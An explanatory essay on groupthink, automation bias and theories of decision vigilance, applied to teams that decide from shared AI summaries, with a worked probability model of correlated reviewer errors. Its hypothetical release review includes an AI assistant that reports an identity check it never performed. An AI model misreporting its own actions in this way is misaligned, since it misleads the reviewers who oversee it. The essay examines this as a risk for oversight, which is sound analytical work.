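# Groupthink and decision vigilance in teams that rely on AI assistance

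## How a team comes to decide from shared AI output

A team decision is a choice that several people make together and are jointly responsible for, such as whether to grant a loan, operate on a patient or release a piece of software. Organizations give such choices to teams because members know different things and can catch mistakes that others miss. Both benefits depend on members looking for the relevant facts, bringing them to the group and questioning the ones that do not fit before the group agrees. For more than half a century, psychologists have studied how groups fail to do this. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have separately examined how operators come to rely on automated systems. The two subjects now overlap because many teams discuss summaries, analyses, code and test results that an AI system produced and that every member has read.

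A colleague who writes a summary can leave out an important fact, as an AI system can, but she usually attends the meeting, remembers what she cut and can explain why. When an AI system writes the summary, perhaps nobody in the meeting has read the source material. A member who doubts a line will often ask the same system about it, and the system may draw on the same files and repeat the mistake. The text also reads well whether or not it is complete, so readers can tell little from its polish about how much it was checked.

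Relying on such a system can still be sensible. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, a retrospective analysis found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so a team that ignored the reviewer would let more of them through. The worry is that people will stop looking for the other two thirds, which the reviewer would also have missed.

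### How much of the material now comes from AI

In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed American adults and found that half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year. Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 28 percent used it a few times a week or more, including 13 percent who used it daily.

People in more senior roles use AI more often. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51 percent of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36 percent of managers and 26 percent of individual contributors. In 2023 the shares were 17, 15 and 9 percent. Leaders, who approve many of the decisions, are therefore about twice as likely to be frequent users as individual contributors, who tend to be closest to the raw material. However, the figures cover all uses of AI at work and don't measure how many decisions teams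 make from AI summaries.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Searching is a large part of checking, and people who spend less time on it may be doing the same search faster or stopping sooner. Survey answers cannot distinguish between the two.

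AI companies are much further along. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an Infobae article on the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that the share had passed 90 percent by September. Each engineer now contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Montoro notes that this number is hard to interpret because the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter, and warned that even this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity.

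The engineers increasingly direct and review code they did not write, and this change in their job matters for team decisions. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude generates it. One employee there described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A person in that position can vote on a release but will struggle to explain an odd test result to the rest of the team.

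The shift extends beyond code. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own account, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, pairs the measure of AI-led work with a measure of how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Overseeing what an agent does on a company's systems is a separate task from checking the conclusions it gives a team, and a company could do one well and the other poorly.

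### Groupthink and automation bias

In the early 1970s, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis gave the name groupthink to the state in which group members' wish for agreement overrides their realistic appraisal of the options. His best-known case was the decision of President Kennedy's advisers to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Groupthink can happen without anyone lying or bullying, as when a member keeps a doubt to herself and the others take her silence for consent. If a harmonious group searches widely, argues about what it finds and still reaches the wrong answer, it has made an ordinary mistake rather than fallen into groupthink.

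Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of finding and checking information oneself. It can affect a person working alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two errors that it produces.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. The dashboard gave no warning about the trailer, and the driver was not looking at the road.

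People make a commission error when they follow a wrong machine recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. The British Post Office scandal is an example, although it involved ordinary accounting software, not AI. The software's errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, for embezzlement. Kahn and colleagues stressed that people accepted the software's output despite substantial evidence against it, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. The case also shows that automation bias can affect an entire organization, even when many people are in a position to object.

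Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Both terms depend on whether the AI was right, whereas automation bias describes how a person reached the decision. A reviewer who approves an AI summary without reading it has shown automation bias even if the summary was entirely true. Many writers blur this distinction, including Kahn and colleagues, who define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely. One of their case studies, on the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, concerns harm from the opposite failure, a bias against the automation. A remedy that only makes people distrust AI may therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

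### Two meanings of vigilance

Researchers use the word "vigilance" for two different abilities, and they often cite studies of one as if they concerned the other.

Decision vigilance is careful search, testing and weighing of information before a choice. This is the sense that matters for theories of group error, and it is what "vigilance" alone means below. The word can also mean sustained attention, the ability to keep watching for rare signals over time, as a radar operator does. Kahn and colleagues use it in something close to this second sense when they write that users under automation bias "decrease their vigilance in monitoring" the system and its task.

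Sustained attention and decision vigilance can fail separately. A tester who has read 400 near-identical records and skims past the strange one has had a lapse of sustained attention, and a break or a shorter shift might have helped. An alert team that sees the strange record but accepts the first comfortable explanation for it has failed at decision vigilance, and rest would do little to fix that. An experiment on how quickly people tire of watching a display is therefore weak evidence about how a committee handles an inconvenient fact.

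### A release review with five people

A hypothetical case helps to separate the causes. Five people meet to decide whether their company should release a new AI assistant that handles customer refunds. An AI system has processed several thousand test runs and written a four-page summary that recommends release. All five have read it. The company has announced the launch date, and nobody in the room can change it. While looking for something else, one of the five opened a few of the raw test records and saw that the assistant had reported an identity check it never carried out. The summary omits this. She does not know whether the fault is in the test or the product, and finding out might take two days.

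Social pressure could keep her quiet even if the deadline and the AI system played no part. Suppose the date can move and each reviewer has sampled the raw records separately. Four colleagues say in turn that the product looks ready. She says nothing about what she saw because she has worked with them for years, she is unsure of it, and raising it would suggest that the others had been careless.

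Schedule pressure can also suppress doubts in a very different team, such as five blunt people who enjoy an argument and have no AI summary. Suppose the launch is on Thursday, the meeting has an hour for thirty items, and resolving an open question takes two days that the team doesn't have. A member who notices something odd but only half understands it may decide that it doesn't deserve a slot, or the chair may move every unconfirmed item to a list for after the launch. Nobody fears disapproval, but the team never spends the time needed to turn the doubt into a finding.

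In a variant of this case, there is no deadline and the colleagues are still frank, but all five rely on the summary. Four of them cannot ask about a result they have never seen. The fifth has seen it, but because the summary omits it, she concludes that somebody must have explained it already. If she asks the AI system, its answer may come from the same processed data that is missing the result. All five then sincerely agree, and their agreement looks like five checks, although it may be worth little more than one.

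If the fault is real, the unanimous vote contains both kinds of automation bias error. Four reviewers made an omission error because they did not look for a problem that the machine had not reported. The fifth made a commission error because she followed the recommendation after seeing a record that contradicted it. Assuring reviewers that they may speak freely does not help the four who have nothing to report, and an extra week does little if everyone spends it rereading the same four pages.

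In practice, these pressures occur together and reinforce each other. A tight deadline makes a ready-made summary more attractive, and once four people have read and accepted it, disagreeing is harder. AI assistance may also reduce the casual exchanges in which someone would normally mention an odd result. An employee quoted by Anthropic called each small request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration." That is one person's impression, and it seems at odds with Gallup's finding that most frequent users notice no change in collaboration. Both could be true if people hold as many meetings as before but ask each other fewer small questions.

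Real release decisions resemble the invented one in several respects. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document Anthropic published in February 2026 about the model's testing, describes how the company decided to release it. Specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and summarized their findings in a report. A separate team reviewed and criticized that report, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy decided which safeguards the model required. This arrangement is more careful than five people and one summary, because it assigns someone to criticize the report before the decision-makers rely on it.

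Even so, the decision-makers depended on the information that reached them. One question was whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds that Anthropic had set for ruling this out, so the answer rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling, but some thought it might already be close with sufficiently powerful tooling. Anthropic reported both findings, though a shorter summary might easily have kept only the first.

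The system card also acknowledges two of the three pressures. Staff used Claude extensively to debug the software that tested Claude, to analyze the results and to fix problems "under time pressure." Anthropic judged that this posed no significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent harmful goals of its own, but warned that in future "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand." Harmful goals are only part of what a team needs to check for, since an innocent bug in an analysis script would mislead every reader of the results just as much as a deliberate one.

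*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an outside commentary on the forum LessWrong, is harsher. It argues that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, that releases now come a month or two apart, and that outside testers get only days. The commentary infers this from the published card, which also describes people reviewing the findings at several stages. The two accounts are compatible if those people are largely reviewing the model's own analysis.

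### Why the kind of evidence matters

Finding out how often the fifth reviewer stays silent, and why, requires combining sources with different weaknesses. Famous disasters have detailed records, sometimes down to who said what in which meeting, which help trace how a doubt got lost. But people study these cases because they ended badly, and many other teams may have deferred to the same kind of leader, under the same kind of deadline, and launched without incident. Hindsight can also distort a case history, since a warning that looks glaring after the accident may have been one of dozens beforehand.

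In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign half the groups a deadline and attribute the difference in decisions between the two halves to the deadline. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, they can also count over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI exactly, which a real release team can rarely do. But the participants are often strangers who meet for an hour and have nothing at stake, so they may behave differently from colleagues who have to keep working together.

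Surveys reach real workplaces and large numbers of people, but they record what people believe about their work. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It is also easy to read too much into associations in surveys. Gallup found that 90 percent of employees who used AI for seven or more purposes said it made them more productive, compared with 45 percent of those who used it for one or two. Wider use might raise productivity, or people who already find AI helpful might use it for more purposes. Either way, the responses don't show whether the work was correct, and employees can't report omission errors they haven't noticed.

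## Theories that explain group error as a failure of vigilance

The fifth reviewer's silence has several possible causes, which an observer at the meeting could not tell apart. Three theories, all older than today's AI systems, explain differently why people stop searching and checking before a decision. Irving Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann attributed the failure to the stress of a hard choice. Janis's account of groupthink applied that idea to close-knit groups. Randy Hirokawa, who studied communication in small groups, focused more on what members talk about than on what they feel.

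### The conflict model

In 1977 Janis and Mann argued that important decisions produce stress, which limits how carefully people think. By "conflict" they meant one person's pull both toward and away from the same course of action. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986), a thesis that tested their model on business executives, explains how the model works.

A person who learns of a threat or an opportunity faces four questions. The first is whether carrying on as before poses a serious risk. If it doesn't, she carries on without looking at alternatives, which Janis and Mann called unconflicted adherence. If it does, she asks whether changing course is risky too. If the obvious change looks safe, she makes it with little checking, which they called unconflicted change.

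Stress builds when both courses of action look dangerous. The decision maker then asks whether she can realistically hope for something better than the least bad option. Without that hope, she slips into defensive avoidance. She puts the decision off, passes it to someone else, or talks herself into the easiest option by exaggerating its benefits and playing down its drawbacks. If she has hope but expects to run out of time, she becomes hypervigilant, scanning the obvious options in near panic and taking the first one that seems to offer an escape. She is vigilant only when she sees serious risk, hopes to find a better option and believes she has enough time to look for it. Janis and Mann therefore expected people to think most carefully under moderate stress, and badly when stress is very low or very high.

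In the release review, carrying on means launching on the announced date. Four reviewers have read a summary that recommends release and mentions no fault, so they conclude there is no risk and go no further. They are calm, and in this model calm people don't search. A reassuring summary can lower vigilance without pressuring anyone.

The fifth reviewer sees danger in both releasing and delaying. Since nobody in the room can move the date, she may also see no hope of a better outcome. All three forms of defensive avoidance are open to her. She can put off dealing with the record until after the launch, assume that whoever ran the tests has dealt with it, or persuade herself that the test was probably broken. If she believed a fix existed but had only the hour-long meeting to find it, she would be more likely to seize on the first patch anyone suggested.

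Janis and Mann defined vigilance by seven criteria, which they treated as matters of degree. The seven defects Janis listed in groupthink decisions are failures on the same seven criteria.

| A vigilant decision maker | The matching defect | How it might look in the release review |
|---|---|---|
| Considers a wide range of options | Incomplete survey of options | The team discusses launching or not launching, and nobody suggests launching with refunds switched off |
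| Considers all the objectives at stake | Incomplete survey of objectives | Members talk about the date and the speed of refunds but never about fraud |
| Weighs the costs and risks of each option | Failure to examine the risks of the preferred choice | Nobody asks what happens if the assistant pays an impostor |
| Searches hard for new information | Poor information search | All five reread the summary and leave the raw records closed |
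| Takes account of new information, even when it is unwelcome | Selective bias in processing information | The fifth reviewer mentions the record and the others call it a test error without looking |
| Reexamines every option before choosing, including those first thought unacceptable | Failure to reappraise rejected options | The team ruled out a staged launch last month and doesn't return to it |
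| Plans in detail for carrying out the choice and for things going wrong | No contingency plan | Nobody knows who may switch the assistant off |

A team can follow the procedure these criteria describe and still be wrong. The standard is also demanding, and the political scientist Alexander George argued that sound decisions don't always need a thorough survey of information and options. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, endorse his point that a leader may reasonably steer a group away from options already discarded for good reasons. A short release meeting isn't necessarily careless if other people did the checking beforehand, but in the invented case the only earlier work is one AI summary.

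There is little evidence for the model itself. Janis and Mann drew it from research on how people react to warnings of floods, air raids and severe illness, then extended it to executives' everyday decisions. Their working assumption was that one mildly worrying consequence is enough to prompt the four questions. Ramon Aldag, a management scholar whom Tait quotes, objected that almost all the well-supported cases involved far more stress than people in organizations usually face.

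Tait's own test gave the model little support. Executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturing companies answered questionnaires about opening or expanding a plant. Janis and Mann's model predicts that those who reported moderate stress would be the most vigilant. Of four measures of vigilance, only the number of alternatives considered showed a weak sign of this pattern (p < .08, short of the usual cutoff of .05). Two others simply rose with stress, and the fourth was unrelated to it. No measure of decision quality was highest at moderate stress. The results are a poor guide to the effects of very high stress, because some executives were recalling decisions up to five years old and choosing a factory site may never cause the near panic that the model associates with extreme stress.

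Other work is more encouraging. Tait describes a study in which Brecher coded accounts of Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973 and found that leaders considered alternatives more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level and less carefully once it became intense. The question about time also has experimental support. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment in which Mann and Tan gave all participants the same amount of time for a task but warned some that they would have to hurry. Those participants came up with fewer alternatives and gave less thought to the consequences. An announced launch date might therefore make reviewers less careful even when they have plenty of time to finish the work.

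### Groupthink as defensive avoidance by a group

Janis and Mann called groupthink "a collective pattern of defensive avoidance." When a group is under threat and has little hope of finding anything better than its leader's proposal, its members relieve the strain by agreeing. Janis described the process as a sequence from initial conditions to a probable bad outcome, and *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out each step.

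In Janis's model, the first cause of groupthink is cohesion, the members' attachment to the group, which he considered necessary but not sufficient. Faults in the organization make groupthink more likely. The group may be cut off from outsiders, have no tradition of impartial leadership, lack rules that require methodical work, or consist of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Janis also described two situational conditions that contribute to groupthink. One is a serious external threat combined with little hope of improving on the leader's solution. The other is a temporary loss of self-esteem caused by recent failures, an overwhelming task or a choice with no morally acceptable option.

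Under these conditions, members start to seek agreement for its own sake, and eight symptoms appear. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) presents them in Janis's three groups. First, members overestimate the group, believing that it is invulnerable and that its cause is moral. Second, they become closed-minded, collectively rationalizing away warnings and stereotyping outsiders. Third, they press for uniformity. Individuals censor their own doubts, everyone mistakes the resulting silence for unanimity, members pressure anyone who dissents, and self-appointed "mindguards" keep troubling information from the group. These symptoms lead to the seven defects in the table and make a good outcome unlikely.

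The release review shows some of these symptoms. The fifth reviewer censors herself, and the other four see a unanimity that doesn't exist. A project manager who took her aside before the meeting and asked her not to bother the chair with a stray record would be a mindguard. The AI summary also kept the record from the group, but no one was using it to protect the chair or the group. The groupthink model treats poor information as a defect caused by agreement-seeking, but here the summary caused it. This is a serious gap in the model for teams that work from shared AI output, because the model explains why the fifth reviewer might keep quiet but not why the other four have nothing to say.

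Janis made nine recommendations for preventing groupthink. The leader should ask every member to evaluate proposals critically, and should accept criticism of her own proposals. She should keep her preference to herself at the start. The organization should give the same question to several groups under different leaders. A group should sometimes split into subgroups to examine a proposal. Members should discuss the matter with trusted associates outside the group and report what they hear. The group should occasionally invite outside experts to challenge the core members. At every meeting, at least one person should be assigned to play devil's advocate and argue against the option the group prefers. When the group faces a rival, it should spend extra time interpreting the rival's warning signals and considering its possible intentions. After reaching a decision, the group should hold a "second-chance"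 meeting to reconsider before going public.

Several of these remedies work by bringing in people who might know or notice something different. The parallel group and the outside expert add less than Janis intended if they read the same four-page summary.

### Tests on foreign-policy crises

Janis built the theory on a handful of American decisions, comparing failures such as the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Other writers have since applied it widely. Rose reviewed 17 case studies, on subjects that included a baseball umpires' strike and the accounting fraud at WorldCom, and nearly all of them reported groupthink. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because most of the researchers started with a decision that had gone badly and then looked for the symptoms.

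The pattern is weak even in Janis's own cases. Aldag and Fuller describe how McCauley reexamined Janis's accounts of six groupthink decisions and two sound ones. Cohesion and external threat were high in all eight, so neither can explain why some went wrong. McCauley also checked six other conditions, which were present 21 times and absent 15 times in the groupthink decisions, and present 5 times and absent 7 times in the sound ones. The surplus in the groupthink decisions comes entirely from the Watergate cover-up, which had all six conditions; without it, they were present 15 times and absent 15 times.

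A better test covers many decisions, good and bad. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War in *Decision Making during International Crises*. They scored each decision for the seven defects, and outside experts rated the outcome of each crisis. Decisions with many defects tended to end worse for US interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

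Using outside experts kept the researchers from grading outcomes to suit their theory, but it could not remove hindsight from the historical accounts behind the process scores. Welch challenged those accounts in a reply, *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), by reexamining the Cuban missile crisis, the best-documented of the 19 cases. He argued that newer evidence showed the sources to be incomplete, and he also questioned the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. One disputed case out of 19 can't overturn a correlation by itself, but if the sources were inadequate for the best-documented crisis, the scores for more obscure ones are less trustworthy. Herek, Janis and Huth returned to the case in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989), published in the same issue as Welch's reply.

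*Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) drew on the same 19 crises to study what causes the defects. Faulty processing was associated with the absence of two traditions, impartial leadership and methodical procedure. It was also associated with Janis's three families of symptoms, which are overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity. It was not associated with two of his supposed causes, similarity among members and a recent failure.

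In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) then studied 31 foreign-policy decisions from 1975 to 1993, with 21 experts rating the results. Both the structure of the group and the quality of its information processing predicted outcomes. Features of the situation had very little effect on either the outcome or how well the group handled information. This finding fits poorly with Janis's theory, in which a threatening situation causes the stress that agreement is meant to relieve. The studies support his description of how groups go wrong more than his explanation of the cause.

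They also don't establish that better procedure causes better results, because an easier crisis may make both an orderly process and a good outcome more likely.

### Aldag and Fuller's critique

By the early 1990s, groupthink was a widely known term, and researchers had cited Janis's work hundreds of times in a few years. Aldag and Fuller reviewed the evidence and concluded that people had accepted the idea largely because it was intuitively appealing. They knew of no study that had tested the whole model, and no study whose results were all consistent with it.

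Aldag and Fuller object partly because most of the support for groupthink came from fiascoes, with few successes for comparison. Hindsight weakens that evidence further. They cite an experiment by Guzzo and colleagues in which people who heard that a group had performed poorly were more likely to report that its members had been unwilling to listen to one another. An investigator who interviews a release team after a harmful launch faces the same problem, as do team members trying to remember the meeting.

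Aldag and Fuller also objected to the fixed chain of causes. Janis insisted on it, and wrote that an analyst had to find practically all of the eight symptoms, along with the conditions that precede them and the defects that follow. Some of his defenders retreated to a looser version in which any subset counts. Aldag and Fuller replied that this is too little evidence of groupthink, since pressure to reach consensus and belief in the rightness of a decision turn up in many healthy groups. Self-censorship and mindguards are better signs because they are less common in other groups.

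A later test of the entire chain supports them. Rose describes an experiment by Park with 64 groups of four students, which measured all 24 variables in the model and confirmed 2 of 23 predictions. Janis's supporters can partly answer this result by pointing out that the students had not worked together before and nothing depended on their decision, so they had little cohesion to protect and little stress to escape. But this defense makes the theory very hard to test, because experimenters can rarely create a close-knit group in a real crisis.

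Laboratory results on cohesion are mixed, and only the effect of a directive leader has consistent support. Aldag and Fuller questioned how much even that finding shows, because a leader who pushes her own view and closes off discussion will, almost by definition, have a group that considers few alternatives.

Their alternative, the general group problem-solving model, keeps many of Janis's variables but describes them neutrally. For example, it replaces his defect "too few alternatives" with "number of alternatives" and leaves open whether more is better. The model begins with the characteristics of the decision (including time pressure, which Janis thought important but left out of his diagram), the structure of the group and the surrounding context. These shape what members perceive and how they treat dissent, which in turn affects how the group defines the problem, generates options and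 chooses. The outcomes include the quality of the decision, whether people accept it, whether it lasts and whether the leader will consult the group again.

Aldag and Fuller's largest change to Janis's model is to add politics. Janis's group members are anxious and mostly passive, while theirs may have aims of their own. The fifth reviewer might feel neither loyalty to her colleagues nor stress, yet say nothing because the launch manager will decide on her promotion. The chair might have called the meeting to get five signatures on a decision that somebody else had already made. Telling people in either situation to speak freely would change little. Aldag and Fuller suspected that remedies aimed at a single meeting often treat a symptom of how the whole organization rewards people.

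The decision rule also matters in their model. If a release needs unanimous consent, one member can stop it, so a member who is only half sure of her doubt may hesitate to raise it. Under majority rule, she can object without stopping the release, though she may not bother if she expects to be outvoted. A company faces part of this problem when it decides which findings are launch-blocking, meaning that they stop a release until someone resolves them. If every doubt blocks a launch, people have a reason to keep small doubts to themselves.

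The model is so broad that it predicts little. Aldag and Fuller called it primarily descriptive and conceded that it gives few guidelines about which of its many elements matter most. They also thought it was premature to abandon groupthink, which remained the most conspicuous source of practical advice for groups in a crisis. By 1998, however, they were calling groupthink "a compelling myth."

The evidence supports only part of what Janis proposed. His seven defects of decision-making hold up fairly well as a checklist, since studies of crises have twice linked poor processing to poor outcomes, using different sets of cases. Impartial leadership and methodical procedure also have reasonable support. Cohesion does not deserve its central place in the theory, and there is little evidence for the fixed sequence from stress to symptoms to failure. A company looking to Janis for advice should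 worry less about whether its reviewers are friends and more about whether the chair states a preference before anyone else has spoken.

### Vigilant interaction theory

Hirokawa started instead from the inconsistent results of studies on communication and group performance, and wanted to know what good groups do in discussion. In the version of his theory that he and Kathryn Rost published in 1992, the way members talk about problems, options and consequences shapes how they think about them, and this determines the quality of the choice. Friendship and fear among members are not part of the theory.

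Hirokawa identified five functions that discussion has to perform. Tower's *Small-Group Interaction among Professional Librarians* (1997) lists them as setting operating procedures, analyzing the problem, establishing criteria for a solution, generating alternatives, and evaluating them. A release team that opens its meeting by voting on the AI system's recommendation skips nearly all of these functions.

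Hirokawa also described five sources of faulty decisions, all of which could occur in the release review. The team may misjudge the problem by treating a question about fraud as a question about readiness. It may pursue the wrong objective, such as keeping to the date. It may misjudge the advantages and drawbacks of an option, or reason badly from what it knows. Or it may have an inadequate information base, as four of the five reviewers do. Janis also lists poor information search, but as a result of seeking agreement. In Hirokawa's theory, a frank and relaxed group can fail simply because its facts are wrong or missing.

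When he compared groups that had made good and bad decisions, he found that both kinds reasoned from premises. The better groups based their premises on facts that members had about each option, while the worse groups' premises had little basis in fact. Members of the better groups also questioned one another's opinions and assumptions. A team that relies on an AI summary might adopt the premise that "the assistant always checks identity." A reviewer who asks how anyone knows this might lead the team to check the raw records. If the only answer is that the summary gives that impression, the team learns that its premise has little support.

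Tower tested the theory on ten groups of four professional librarians. Each group had 30 minutes to design a program for training library staff in new technology. Three judges scored the plans out of 28 for appropriateness, workability, completeness and timeliness. Tower classified every remark in the recorded discussions by its function. She then split the groups into four more effective and six less effective ones.

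What the groups talked about was weakly related to how well they did. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.145. With 2,002 remarks, the result was highly statistically significant, but the test treats the remarks as independent when they came from only ten conversations.

Disagreement among the judges is another problem. Correlations between pairs of judges' scores were .67, .29 and .26, which Tower took as basic agreement. One judge gave a group's plan 25 points and another gave the same plan 10. Scores this noisy could hide a strong effect of good discussion or, in a sample of ten, produce a spurious one.

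In Tower's study, groups that talked more about procedure did worse (a correlation of −.57, p < .084), but this is weak evidence for cutting procedure from a release meeting. Only 50 of the 2,002 remarks were about procedure, and in the pooled counts they made up almost the same share of talk in the better groups (19 of 788) as in the worse ones (31 of 1,214). Tower suggests that procedural remarks become counterproductive once a group has settled how to proceed. This is plausible, and it fits Schafer and Crichlow's finding in favor of methodical procedures, since a team with an established method has less need to discuss it.

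The more effective groups devoted about 62 percent of their remarks to generating solutions, compared with 50 percent in the less effective groups. Using that share alone, Tower correctly classified eight of the ten groups as more or less effective. But she tested the rule on the same groups she had derived it from, and labeling every group "less effective" would have been right for six. The less effective groups spent more of their remarks analyzing the problem (26 percent against 18) and somewhat more evaluating alternatives, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of the theory predicts. Tower's explanation is that the librarians already understood the problem and did not need to discuss it at length.

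She concluded that the study supports Hirokawa. It supports the general claim that discussion and performance are connected, but gives little support to the claim that all five functions help. Counting remarks may be a poor way to measure vigilance. One good question about where a number came from can help a group more than twenty comments about the number, and a group could perform every function at length while discussing four pages that leave out the crucial fact.

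### Where the theories disagree about the release review

The theories make different predictions when one feature of the review changes, for example if the company makes the launch date movable and gives the team two more days. Under the conflict model, this should help the fifth reviewer a good deal, because she now has both time and a reason to hope for a better outcome. The other four still see no risk, so they will probably not use the extra days to search. Under Janis's account, even the fifth reviewer may stay quiet if the chair has already praised the product and the team is close-knit. Under Hirokawa's theory, the two days matter only if the discussion changes, for example because someone asks what the summary is based on.

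Suppose the company replaces the team with five strangers and a chair who keeps her opinion to herself. Groupthink in Janis's strict sense can't occur, because the group has no cohesion. The fifth reviewer has one less reason to stay silent, but she may still have political reasons, and an impossible deadline could still push her into defensive avoidance. The four who never saw the record still don't know what it contains.

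A third change is to make each reviewer open a sample of raw records and state what evidence supports the claim that the assistant checks identity. Hirokawa's theory gives the clearest reason to expect an improvement, because the exercise gives the group better information and tests a premise. On the conflict model, it could also help the four calm reviewers, since someone who finds a faked identity check can no longer believe that launching is safe. But if the date is still fixed, all five reviewers would probably be in the fifth reviewer's position, with a worrying fact and no hope of acting on it, and Janis and Mann would expect them to explain that fact away.

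A company could learn which of these problems it has by asking reviewers to write down privately, before they meet, anything that bothers them. Only the fifth reviewer would write anything. If she describes the record clearly but then says nothing in the meeting, she is complying with the group or protecting her own interests. If she calls it a probable test error without having looked into it, she explained it away before anyone could pressure her.

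## Why several reviewers with one source can count as few

Four of the five reviewers would leave their private notes blank because they saw nothing in the summary to worry about. A team can therefore fail even when nobody wants to conform, and we can use simple probability to estimate roughly how often.

### The release review in numbers

Suppose the product has one serious defect, and the company will delay the launch if any reviewer finds it. Without AI, each of the five reviewers checks her own sample of the raw test records and misses the defect with probability 0.3. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, all five miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024.

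Now suppose all five reviewers read the same AI summary. Nine times out of ten it includes the defect, and each reviewer then misses it with probability only 0.1. When the summary omits the defect, each reviewer misses it with probability 0.9, because they hardly look anywhere else. A single reviewer's miss rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, down from 0.3 without the summary. But the probability that all five miss the defect is 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or about 0.059, which is about 24 times as high as before. Nearly all of this comes from the cases where the summary omits the defect and so misleads all five reviewers at once.

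| Chance of missing the defect | No AI, independent reviewers | One shared AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 30% | 18% |
| At least three of the five | 16% | 11% |
| All five | 0.24% | 5.9% |

The team with the summary does better under majority rule but much worse when only one reviewer needs to catch the problem. The bottom row seems the better guide to a release review, since a reviewer who finds a faked identity check can show the others the record and they can confirm it.

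To match the five independent reviewers, the summary would have to omit the defect no more than about 0.4 percent of the time. The team could also have one member work without the summary. She would miss the defect 30 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for each of her colleagues, but the chance that all five miss it would fall from 5.9 to 2.0 percent.

The correlation between reviewers measures how strongly their misses coincide. Two reviewers both miss the defect with probability 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.18² = 0.0324. The difference, 0.0576, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of one reviewer's result, 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476, gives a correlation r of about 0.39.

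A standard formula converts the correlation between reviewers' results into an effective number of independent reviewers. When n results have the same variance v and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (n−1)r)/n. The average of m independent results has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n−1)r). For five reviewers and r = 0.39, m is about two. Adding more reviewers helps little, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

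The formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance that every reviewer misses the defect. These five reviewers all miss it 5.9 percent of the time, while two independent reviewers, each with a miss rate of 0.18, would both miss it 3.2 percent of the time. The five together therefore catch the defect slightly less often than two independent reviewers would.

These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions exaggerate the contrast. Reviewers without AI probably don't miss things independently, since some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all defects are easy, with a miss rate of 0.1, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 0.5. The average miss rate is still 0.3, but all five reviewers miss a defect about 1.6 percent of the time, and the summary makes this about four times as likely instead of 24 times. The example also assumes that the reviewers are equally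 good, never raise false alarms and don't talk to each other.

The most important assumption in this example is that reviewers who have a summary stop searching the raw records, which is the only reason the summary does harm. If reviewers with a faulty summary searched as carefully as reviewers without one, each would miss an omitted defect 30 percent of the time, and all five would miss it only about a tenth as often as the team without AI.

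### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a group's vote. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Five independent reviewers who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 84 percent of the time.

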